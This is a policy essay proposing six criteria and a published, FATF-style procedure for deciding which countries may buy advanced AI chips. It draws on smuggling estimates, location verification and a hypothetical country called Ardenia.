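BIS listed Singapore for its risk of diversion without publishing how it measured that risk. An exporting government could measure it, along with the other dangers that compute brings, by looking at six things a country does. FATF assessors grade laws and results separately because many countries pass laws they hardly use, and doing the same would help here. The assessor should also avoid measures like the visa refusal rate, which the deciding government produces itself.

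| Criterion | Danger it bears on | What an assessor would observe | Who could observe it | How a state could pass on paper only | Likely cost to a poor country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control law and enforcement | Military power of a rival | What officials did with a sample of chip shipments | Visiting assessors with customs records | Pass a law and never use it | Moderate: licensing staff and trained customs officers |
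| Cooperation with end-use checks | Military power of a rival | Days from request to entry, and what inspectors could open | The exporting government | Admit inspectors only after long notice | Low |
| Knowing where chips are | Military power of a rival; unsupervised development | Working chips matched to serial numbers | Auditors, chipmakers | Copy a register from invoices | Low if chipmakers run the checks |
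| Security of data centres | Theft and misuse of models | How far hired testers get when they try to break in | Accredited testers | Collect certificates for written policies | High, mostly for operators |
| Identifying large compute customers | Military power of a rival; misuse | Customer files compared with billing records | Auditors, the national regulator | Accept company names without asking who owns them | Moderate |
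| Oversight of large training runs | Unsupervised development | Notices, evaluations and incident reports, and the follow-up | Mostly the national regulator | Require reports that nobody reads | High: experts are scarce |

### Laws that someone enforces

Most countries that buy AI chips don't make them, so an export control law does little to prevent diversion unless it also covers goods that local companies resell or that pass through a port. Malaysia's permit rule covers both for American AI chips, whereas Singapore's prosecutors need a false declaration or a fraud to bring a case. An assessor could learn this by reading the laws.

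To find out whether a law works, the assessor could draw a random sample of chip shipments from customs records and check what officials did with each one, such as whether they compared the permit with the cargo or confirmed that the importer existed. This would be more useful than counting prosecutions, but officials who check the documents can still be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compared ten ways of checking on exported chips and rated document checks the least effective, because a moderately capable smuggler can defeat them with forged papers.

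Several countries have already promised, in trade agreements with the United States, to align their export controls with American ones and to coordinate enforcement, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. Because these promises were part of a trade bargain, they are weak evidence of what the countries' customs officers do.

Training people to apply a law costs more than drafting it. A poor country could save money by covering only chips above a published TPP threshold, since few companies import them, and leaving a full list of sensitive goods for later.

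### Inspectors who can get in, and enough of them

For a poor country, cooperation with end-use checks is probably the cheapest criterion to meet, because the government mainly has to let inspectors in. Singapore's case shows that a country should get credit for cooperating even when inspectors find something wrong.

BIS gives each check one of three ratings. "Favorable" means that the buyer complied, and "unfavorable" means that there were signs of a violation. "Unverified" means that the officer couldn't finish the check, according to the Commerce Department inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), whether because inspectors couldn't enter the site or because they couldn't find the buyer. A country test would have to separate these two cases, since a government may be to blame when inspectors can't enter a site but not when they can't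 find a buyer.

American inspectors are also scarce. In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 checks on all kinds of controlled products in 73 countries, an average of 25 per country. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 per cent of them. Axios (2025) reported in June that there were 12 such officers. That is about 135 checks each, or one every two working days, which leaves too little time to count 5,000 chips.

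For China and Hong Kong, the auditors found 642 post-shipment checks among 9.3 million exports over five fiscal years, or one for every 14,600. BIS picks riskier shipments to check, so the ratio understates how well it covers them. However, BIS managers learned from the audit that 99 of those checks had stayed open for months or years, and that inspectors had never carried out 23 of them.

BIS asked for enough money in fiscal 2027 to raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to over 65, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg puts the whole request at $450 million and 1,077 positions. GAO, the congressional auditor, counted 585 funded positions in 2024. Without more inspectors, many countries will have almost no inspection record. An assessor should treat a missing record as unknown, because a good or bad mark would reflect American staffing.

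Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the allegation that the scheme used non-working replicas to pass an inspection, and recommend that inspectors check that equipment runs as well as read its labels. Surprise visits also make deception harder, so a test could measure how quickly a government allows a visit.

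### How many chips go astray

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and adjusted for undetected cases and possibly false allegations. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

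The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggled chips investigators catch. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be about 350,000 if these cases were 80 per cent of it, and 2.8 million if they were 10 per cent. Epoch AI considered both rates plausible. The evidence from the grey market narrows the range only slightly.

Earlier estimates are broadly consistent with this one. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

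Epoch AI does not break down its total by the countries the chips passed through, and any breakdown would be unreliable given this much uncertainty. An exporting government therefore can't use public numbers to rank Thailand against Brazil on diversion. It could still assess precautions, such as whether a country's companies can account for their chips.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

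A register that a company fills in from its invoices proves only that the company bought the chips. But an advanced AI chip holds a secret key that it can use to prove its identity. A server in a known place can send the chip a challenge and time the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is within 750 km. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip might still be in Malaysia, but replies to more servers would narrow down the area. Tim Fist of the think tank IFP told Reuters to expect a general, country-level location.

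A fast reply from a chip rules out distant locations, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because crowded networks and indirect cable routes also delay signals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the method's accuracy in different regions, false alarms and how to handle millions of chips as open questions. A poor country with few servers nearby would probably get more ambiguous results, and an assessor should not count ambiguous results against it.

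Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, though they based their ratings on judgement and not on tests. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. The method is cheap:

- The chipmaker would pay less than $1 million to develop the firmware.
- The network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, or under 3 per cent of the budget that BIS requested for 2027.

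Determined operators can tamper with the timing, and a chip sends no signal until someone installs it and connects it to a network. Even so, a chip that never sends one would give inspectors a reason to visit.

Spot checks could cover some of these gaps. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a tenth of a buyer's chips were missing, a random request for 30 would expose the loss about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). BIS would first need a central register of chips and their owners, which it does not have. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), anyone trying to find chips already sold would probably have to rely on owners' own reports, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

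The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make some check of this kind compulsory. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose location pings or "periodic" site audits. Rehman objects that periodic visits need not be random, so a company could prepare for them.

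Industry bodies have fought the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. But Nvidia has announced software that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in, and Avellar and Grunewald report that it is developing location verification based on signal delays. This weakens the argument in Hoefer's *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that tracking was not yet viable.

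A stronger objection is that location checks could drive away foreign buyers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia fears losing foreign customers' trust, and that critics expect some governments to turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Delay-based checks do not need a "kill switch" or expose the data on the chip, but a government might still dislike having American companies time signals from its computers. Having a neutral body run the servers might help.

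The annual US defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote on it that week. If it became law, a country could meet much of the location criterion by letting chipmakers track the chips.

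### Why sales figures would mislead about Singapore

Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global revenue from chip sales to Singapore, but only about 1 per cent of the chips were used there, according to the 2025 figures in Tham's report. Sellers recorded the sales in Singapore but shipped most of the other chips straight to their destinations in other countries.

An assessor who compared the chips sold to Singapore with the chips found there would find roughly one for every 22 on the books, so about 95 per cent would appear to be missing. (These figures treat shares of revenue as shares of chips, which is not exact, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.) Singapore would appear to have the world's worst leak of chips even if every buyer had obeyed the law.

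The same test would make countries where the chips end up look better than they are. Suppose a company registered in Singapore installs 10,000 chips in Ardenia, the invented country of earlier sections, and 3,000 later vanish. Ardenia has 7,000 chips and no recorded sales, so it appears to have more chips than it should.

Something like this may have happened with Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose case preceded the November rule. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The shortfall of about 50,000 concerned data centres in Malaysia. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the missing chips may have reached China.

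A fairer test would count chips where they are installed and judge each government on what it controls. Malaysia would be judged on the chips installed there. Singapore would be judged on the 1 per cent on its territory, and on whether companies registered there tell the truth about the rest and disclose their owners. Its record on policing those companies is mixed, but its prosecutors have charged three men with fraud.

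### Protecting models from thieves

A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't need to move any chips, so a country could account for every processor and still lose the most valuable thing in the building. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of protection by the attacker that a site could resist:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who look for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
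4. Most operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
5. The operations to which those agencies give top priority.

This scale suits a country test because an assessor can check the lower levels by having accredited testers try to break in and recording how far they get. The January 2025 chip rule took a step in this direction by requiring outside assessors to confirm approved operators' cybersecurity every year. Certificates are easy to collect because many of them cover written policies, not what guards do in practice. Break-in tests also fail at the top levels, because few testers can match a state agency that spends months on one target.

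The host government may itself steal data, since it controls the police and may be able to order an operator to hand data over. A security certificate issued by that government gives no assurance against this risk, so an assessor would also need to know which laws allow officials to seize data and whether a court reviews the use of those laws.

Strong security is expensive, but a poor country would need it only at sites that store unreleased or closed models. A data centre that runs models anyone can download holds no secret weights, so ordinary security would be enough.

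This criterion can also conflict with location checks. Some of the most secure sites cut their computers off from the internet, so those computers can't answer a remote server that checks their location. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, points out that the bill's option of site audits would work for such sites. A country test would also need to allow audits, or operators would lose marks for good security.

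### Knowing who rents the computers

A cloud company knows from billing how many chips each customer uses, but it may know much less about who the customer is. The assessor could pick some of the largest customers and ask the company to show who ultimately owns each one. Governments that have built good registers of company owners for the FATF could reuse them here at little extra cost.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors also work out how much computing each customer did:

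Total operations = peak speed per chip × share of peak speed used × seconds × number of chips

A customer who rents 760 H100s for 90 days and runs them at half of peak speed could perform roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The November 2026 remote-access rule applies at about this number of chips. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at peak, and 990 trillion × 0.5 × 7.8 million seconds × 760 gives the total. This is an estimate of what the customer could have done with the chips. It can't distinguish training a model from running one, since both can produce the same total.

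Customers can spread their work over several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald would like cloud companies to share warning signs with each other, as banks do to detect fraud. They rate identity checks as only moderately effective, because a sophisticated buyer can hide behind other companies. They also note that some of the most worrying uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of computing power, so identity checks limited to large customers would miss them.

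Smuggling estimates leave out rented compute. A country with no smuggling could therefore still rent a restricted company all the computing power it wanted.

### Watching large training runs

To find out whether a developer is training a system it can't control, somebody in government has to know about the training run, understand the results of safety evaluations and hear when something goes wrong. More customs work can't substitute for this.

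The European Union has the most developed rules. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, protect it and report serious incidents. The 760 rented H100s above would take about ten months to perform that many operations. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also places safety duties on developers of the largest models.

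The EU's law applies to developers that offer their models in the EU, wherever they trained them. A developer could rent a cluster in Ardenia, train a model there and keep it for internal use without the EU or the Ardenian government necessarily hearing about it. A test of host countries would therefore have to include whether the host requires anything of its own data centres, such as notice when one customer uses more than a set amount of computing.

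An assessor could check the notices a regulator has received against physical evidence. Electricity companies know which sites draw tens of megawatts, so a poor country could start with a list of its biggest power users and ask why any data centre on it had reported nothing. Researchers have proposed more precise methods. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 already has counters for its operations and power consumption that engineers could adapt for this purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using power sensors and devices that record a sample of the traffic between chips to reveal large computations that an operator had not declared. These proposals are for future treaties, and a country test could not rely on them today.

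Incident reports are the easiest part of the test to fake. An empty register may mean that there were no incidents or that nobody reported them, and an outsider cannot tell which. The assessor could instead look at how the regulator handled the reports it received, or simulate an incident and see who responds.

The main cost is hiring people who can judge an evaluation, because there are few of them and AI companies compete for them. Small states could share a team or borrow one. A country with no cluster large enough to train an advanced model should not have to meet this criterion.

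### Whether diversion control is only geopolitics

The forbidden buyer in a diversion case is now usually a Chinese company, so a country that scores well on export law, inspections and location checks is helping the United States stay ahead of China. The government of Indonesia or Brazil could fairly call that an American foreign policy goal presented as a safety measure.

Measuring how well Malaysian customs officers do their jobs cannot settle whose army should have AI chips. The usual reply is that keeping AI-designed weapons from a hostile military is itself a safety goal, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gives reasons of this kind for its November 2026 rule. But a non-aligned government may be just as worried about American weapons.

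American policy makes this harder. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider licences for H200 sales to Chinese buyers. A smuggled H200 is as fast as a licensed one. Licences limit volume and place some conditions on the buyer, which smugglers avoid, but part of what smugglers violate is the US government's right to decide which sales to allow. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that location checks only make sense if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this might not last.

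One way to test the objection is to consider a different rival, such as Russia. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published by AI Frontiers, cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Another audit, Commerce OIG (2026), describes how BIS uses the same end-use checks against diversion to Russia and Belarus. An honest customs service, quick answers to inspectors and an accurate count of chips would be just as useful against diversion to Russia as against diversion to China. But the list of risky countries would change, because smugglers would use different routes. India, for example, is not among the five countries that BIS listed in November.

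If there were no rival state and the danger came from criminals or a careless developer, data-centre security and oversight of training runs would matter just as much. So would knowing where large clusters are and who rents them, because a regulator can't supervise computers it can't find. Export control law and foreign inspections would matter much less, although they would still help keep chips out of places with no supervision.

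Several current American conditions fail this test. The remote-access rule depends on whether a customer's head office or ultimate parent is in a country of concern, which has nothing to do with how carefully the customer develops AI. The exemption for buyers with an American parent fails for the same reason, although American courts can at least reach the parent. The investment pledges asked of Gulf governments would be irrelevant to safety whichever country was the rival.

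The objection therefore applies to the list of forbidden buyers but not to most of the test. An assessor can measure whether a country keeps its promises about the chips on its territory without taking a view on China. The exporting government still chooses which buyers those promises exclude, and it would have to defend that choice as foreign policy.

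## How a published procedure for compute access could work

Scoring countries has no effect unless an institution is required to act on the scores. The five regimes described so far differ greatly on the four questions from the opening section.

| Regime | Who writes the test? | Who measures? | What follows from a result? | How does a country get out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF grey list | FATF members, who publish it | Officials from other governments | Fixed scores trigger a review, then members decide by consensus | It completes a dated action plan and passes a visit |
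| MTCR membership | The members, with no formal list of requirements | The members, partly through visits | Nothing automatic, and one veto keeps an applicant out | It persuades every member to admit it |
| Visa Waiver Program | Congress, in a published statute | Mostly US officials | A high refusal rate keeps a country out, but a low one guarantees nothing | It meets the conditions, if officials tell it which one it failed |
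| US chip rule, January 2025 | BIS, for companies only | Outside assessors, for companies only | BIS caps a country's chips according to its tier | An agreement raises the cap but not the tier |
| US licence list, November 2026 | BIS, which has published no test | BIS, from its own evidence | Every buyer without an American parent needs a licence | BIS has described no way out |

Only the FATF answers all four questions publicly, so its procedure is the obvious one to copy, though it would need changes because compute differs from money, missiles and visas.

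### What is different about compute

Thousands of banks, each making its own decision, impose the cost of grey listing. With AI chips, one government can stop most of the supply. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A chip regime would therefore need few members, but a buyer would have almost no other source if the supplier broke its own rules.

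Chips are also hard to recall. A government that removes a country from a visa programme can stop the next visitor, but if it withdraws a country's access to chips, those already exported keep working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls rely on governments being able to check how buyers use chips after the sale, yet do nothing to make such checks possible. The supplier's leverage therefore lies mostly in future sales. Belfield thinks this leverage is strong, because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. That is true for a company competing to train the most advanced models, but a criminal group could do plenty of harm with old chips.

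A country that guards its AI chips badly may never suffer for it. Money laundering hurts foreigners, but it also brings more corruption and crime to the country that allows it. If a company in Ardenia, the invented country, let thieves copy a model, most of the victims could live elsewhere. Belfield compares such a place to a tax haven and calls it a "compute haven". Its government has little reason to reform, so outside incentives matter more than they do for money laundering.

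AI thresholds become outdated quickly, because one that covers only the leading developers today will cover many ordinary companies in a few years. The missile regime has used a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range since 1987. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested licensing training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, and by 2024 Belfield was treating 10²⁶ as the emerging standard. Running at half their peak speed, 760 H100s would take a month to reach 10²⁴ operations and more than eight years to reach 10²⁶.

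FATF assessors can work mostly from laws, statistics and interviews. But evidence of chip smuggling often comes from intelligence services or unfinished criminal investigations, and a government that publishes it may lose the source or the case.

### Who would judge, and by what standard

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. A country could qualify by licensing large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data-centre operators would have to account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed developers. The organisation would check that the country had adopted these rules and could enforce them, probably by grading outcomes as the FATF does.

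Other governments would penalize uncertified countries by refusing to sell them chips or import their products that rely on AI. To stay certified, a country would have to write these bans into its own law. The penalties would therefore apply unless governments agreed to waive them, which avoids the usual difficulty of getting governments to agree to punish a rule-breaker. The scheme could still collapse if a few large markets left it. Certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, so a certified country could still be refused for other reasons.

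Trager and colleagues cite as a precedent the rising share of countries that follow the FATF's recommendations, but that figure mostly reflects laws rather than enforcement. Aviation is a more useful model because an international body writes the standard and a single government decides on access to its own market. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how governments supervise their airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses each country against those standards and can ban the airlines of a country that falls short.

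*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes offering countries benefits in return for regulation. Members would regulate the most advanced AI systems on their territory, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. Poorer members could choose among benefits such as subsidised access to models, computing capacity to run them, or cash. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would evaluate one another. Powerful states would also use their own intelligence and diplomacy. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

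O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, acknowledges three gaps. The content of the safety standards is undecided. A country might accept shared chips and model weights, then leave the arrangement and keep them. Governments may also be lenient with their own leading companies or military projects. The last problem would arise mainly in the supplier states, since most leading developers are American.

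Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" more closely follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries that don't comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Belfield's agreement, a new AI agency would write the safeguards and help monitor them, and members would sell large quantities of the newest chips only to countries found to comply. Members could reassess a refused country once it had changed its practices.

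The agreement would start with a register of chips. Belfield thinks that reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough at first, and that these companies could easily track and report their transfers. The controls would cover only the newest AI chips, fewer than one in every 400,000 chips. Random audits and security features on the chips would come next, and access would not depend on how a country regulates AI until the last phase. Belfield expects critics to say the agreement unfairly divides countries into haves and have-nots, as they say of the nuclear treaty, and expects big buyers such as the United Arab Emirates to resent it.

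Some later proposals would give the decision to an international body. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN that would set quotas for individual buyers. Each quota would combine safety, geopolitical and developmental considerations, so a buyer with a small quota could not tell which had counted against it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a shared list of controlled countries, with licences issued by an international authority, and warns that such an agreement would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break it.

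Washington think tanks have mostly wanted the United States to keep deciding which countries get access. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended revising the tiers to treat India, Israel and Poland better and using chips as leverage in deals with undecided countries. CNAS (2025) favoured a separate partnership with each important country. The Gulf states, for instance, would get secure data centres, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the United States in compute.

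| Proposal | Who judges | Standard | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A new international organisation | Licensing rules and their enforcement | No chips, and no market for products that use the country's AI |
| O'Keefe | Central experts, other members and powerful states | Jointly agreed safety rules | Expulsion, and loss of advanced chips and models |
| Belfield | A new agency and the participating states | The agency's safeguards, and chip tracking | No large purchases of the newest chips until the country complies |
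| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | A council under the G7, the OECD or the UN | Shared control lists and quotas | Fines, suspended export rights and loss of suppliers |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2025 | The US government | Revised country tiers | Less favourable terms |

Meanwhile, the United States has been building a group with a much simpler test for membership. Pax Silica, the American-led declaration on AI supply chains, grew from 7 signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). *Verifying the Stack* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, cites it in support of "Trusted Partner Coalitions", lasting networks of allies that would go beyond purely restrictive export controls. Members are due to get a "Pax Pass", with pre-approved processing for AI goods they ship through Panama, according to The National's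 *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

Signing an agreement such as Pax Silica shows little about how well a country guards its chips. Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts India's place in the middle tier of the January 2025 rule with the access that Pax Silica promises to "trusted partners", a group India joined by signing. *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025) placed Singapore in Washington's AI "inner circle", but that did not keep it off the licence list. In June 2026, 35 countries also signed a separate statement on AI, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. If access depended on that commitment, a government might lose favour for supervising large training runs, which a safety test would reward.

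### Separate lines for entry and exit

The proposals focus on who should decide and give much less detail on how a country would recover from a bad result. The United Nations has decades of experience moving countries on and off its list of least developed countries, which receive special support. A UN expert committee reviews the list every three years and uses different thresholds for joining and leaving.

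| Measure, 2024 review | To join the list | To leave it |
|---|---|---|
| National income per person | $1,088 or below | $1,306 or above |
| Human assets index | 60 or below | 66 or above |
| Economic vulnerability index | 36 or above | 32 or below |

According to the UN, a country joins the least developed country (LDC) category only if it meets all three thresholds at one review, and it may object to being included. To leave, it must meet any two of the exit thresholds at two reviews in a row, or have an income per person of at least $3,918, three times the usual exit level, at both reviews. A preparation period of three to five years follows, according to the UN's *Graduation from the LDC category*, so leaving takes at least six years from the first review at which the country meets the exit criteria.

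A country with an income of $1,200 per person is between the two income thresholds, so that measure gives no reason to add or release it. This gap keeps small changes in the data from moving countries back and forth. The second review catches improvements that don't last. In 2024 Angola, Timor-Leste and Zambia lost their eligibility to leave because they no longer met the exit criteria, according to the UN's *Previous Triennial Reviews and Graduation Decisions*. Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania met the criteria for the first time and have to wait until 2027 for their second review. The committee doesn't decide on scores alone, and it put off its decision on the Comoros and Myanmar.

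Countries lose support when they leave the UN's list of least developed countries, so a slow exit protects them. Countries on a chip list would lose investment for as long as they stayed on it, so a six-year wait would be far too long. A compute regime should copy the UN's gap between entry and exit thresholds and its requirement of two good results, but with months between assessments.

### A procedure built from older parts

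The procedure below is a hypothetical illustration, not an existing proposal. Most of its parts come from the regimes described above, but the scores, thresholds and time limits are invented.

1. The deciding body publishes the test a year before using it. Assessors give a country 0 to 3 points for each of the six criteria, from export law to oversight of training runs, for a maximum of 18. A total of 8 or less starts the process, and a country can leave after scoring 11 or more twice in a row, six months apart.
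2. A country with a failing score gets a 12-month warning period. Its buyers still need no licences, but together they can import no more chips than in the previous year, so that they can't stockpile.
3. Assessors then score the country again. A total of 9 or more closes the case. Otherwise the country goes on a public list, with an action plan that gives every item a date and a measurable result.
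4. Buyers in a listed country can still get chips under interim licences. Officials answer within 30 days and presume approval for any data centre that has passed an independent security test and chip count. A university that wants 64 chips only has to give notice.
5. After two passing scores, assessors from at least five governments visit and check a random sample of chips and shipments.
6. The body publishes its scores and reasons for every decision. Secret evidence can trigger an inspection, but it can't lower a score unless the inspectors confirm it.
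7. A country can appeal to a panel of people who took no part in the assessment. They have 90 days to decide whether the evidence supports the score. The country's status stays the same in the meantime.
8. In an emergency, such as strong evidence of large-scale smuggling, the exporting government can require licences at once, but only for 90 days unless the assessors confirm the problem.

The warning period, action plan and visit come from the FATF, and the emergency clause resembles the one in the Visa Waiver statute. The UN also announces its thresholds in advance. For example, UN DESA (2023) stated which index thresholds would apply at the 2024 review.

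Interim licences have less of a track record. The closest model is the approval of data-centre operators under the January 2025 rule, which BIS never enforced. Some buyers might welcome the conditions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that many users in countries with a high risk of diversion will want chips that can prove compliance with licence terms. The appeal has the weakest precedent. US law bars courts from reviewing visa-waiver decisions, and the UN committee only invites a country to comment before deciding.

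Publishing the conditions lets outsiders repeat the scoring, but it doesn't make the test good. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses stated conditions to rank governments' rules on AI agents from tier S to tier D. A government with a policy specific to agents gets at least a B. To get an A, it also needs rules on permissions or oversight, and regulatory action. A government could therefore earn a B for a policy that nobody applies, so the compute test should give most of its points for what assessors observe in practice.

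### Ardenia's four years

Suppose assessors first score Ardenia in March 2028. The table gives its results.

| Criterion | Mar 2028 | Mar 2029 | Mar 2030 | Sep 2030 | Mar 2031 | Sep 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export law that officials enforce | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Access for inspectors | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowing where chips are | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Security of data centres | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
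| Checks on large customers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Oversight of training runs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total out of 18** | **7** | **8** | **11** | **9** | **12** | **12** |

Ardenia's score of 7 starts a warning period on 1 April 2028. Ardenian buyers imported 8,000 H100s in the previous year, so they can import up to 8,000 more before April 2029. The government starts letting inspectors in at a day's notice, which earns it a point, but its customs officers still approve shipments without looking inside the boxes. Its score is then 8, one point short of the 9 it needs, so Ardenia goes on the list on 1 April 2029.

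Ardenia appeals because its prosecutors have just charged two smugglers. In July the panel rejects the appeal and explains in writing that the charges came after the assessment and will count in the next one. The action plan gives Ardenia until December 2029 to train 40 customs officers and until March 2030 to register every advanced chip in the country. Meanwhile, a cloud company whose data centre has passed a chip count gets a licence for 2,000 chips in three weeks, while a rival that refuses a count has to wait for a full investigation.

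In March 2030 Ardenia scores 11 and needs one more good result. Then a new government moves the trained customs officers to other work, and the chip register falls months behind. The September score drops to 9, so Ardenia has to start again. It brings the officers back, improves security at its data centres and scores 12 twice. Assessors visit in October 2031, and Ardenia leaves the list on 1 December, after 32 months. Without the relapse it could have left after 20.

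With a single threshold of 10 and no second assessment, Ardenia would have left the list in March 2030, returned in September and left again in March 2031, changing status too often for any company to plan a data centre around. The gap between the thresholds would also keep Ardenia off the list if it slipped to 9 in 2033, because only a score of 8 or less starts a new case.

However, Ardenia leaves despite scoring only one point for oversight of training runs, because its good marks on diversion raise its total. The body could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each criterion. It could also exempt Ardenia's ordinary buyers from licences but still require one for any cluster large enough to train an advanced model.

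### Who should run it

Three kinds of body could run this procedure: BIS alone, an allied body of the chipmaking states and their close partners, or an international body open to every country. Nobody has tried any of these, so the comparison below is a judgement about how each would handle the main objections.

**A supplier will not bind itself.** BIS can change its export rules without advance notice. In September 2025 it extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, and two months later it suspended that rule for a year. On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, it published a further delay of two months, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Even a perfect score might not protect a country from sudden restrictions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to its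 newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the department's letter required a licence for any foreign person worldwide, with no exception for allies, and that the more widely used model became available abroad again on 1 July.

Congress can bind officials more firmly than officials can bind themselves. Officials seem to have treated the statutory limit on visa refusals as a real constraint, even though they kept the right to reject a country that met it. A published procedure would also benefit the supplier by giving foreign governments a reason to open their data centres and count their chips. In an allied body, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could make their own cooperation on export controls conditional on fair procedure. O'Keefe hopes formal rules would restrain the more powerful members in this way. An international body would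 have the least power over Washington, which could ignore its certificates.

**Public tests invite evasion.** Chip designers have built products to fit just inside published limits, and governments could prepare for inspections in the same way. The body can publish its criteria but keep secret which sites and serial numbers it will check. If a government prepares by actually counting its chips, the test has achieved its purpose. Companies that stay just below a threshold are a harder problem, so the body would need to revise its numbers often and, like the FATF, let members nominate a country on the basis of specific evidence. BIS could revise the numbers fastest, and a body that needed worldwide agreement would probably be slowest.

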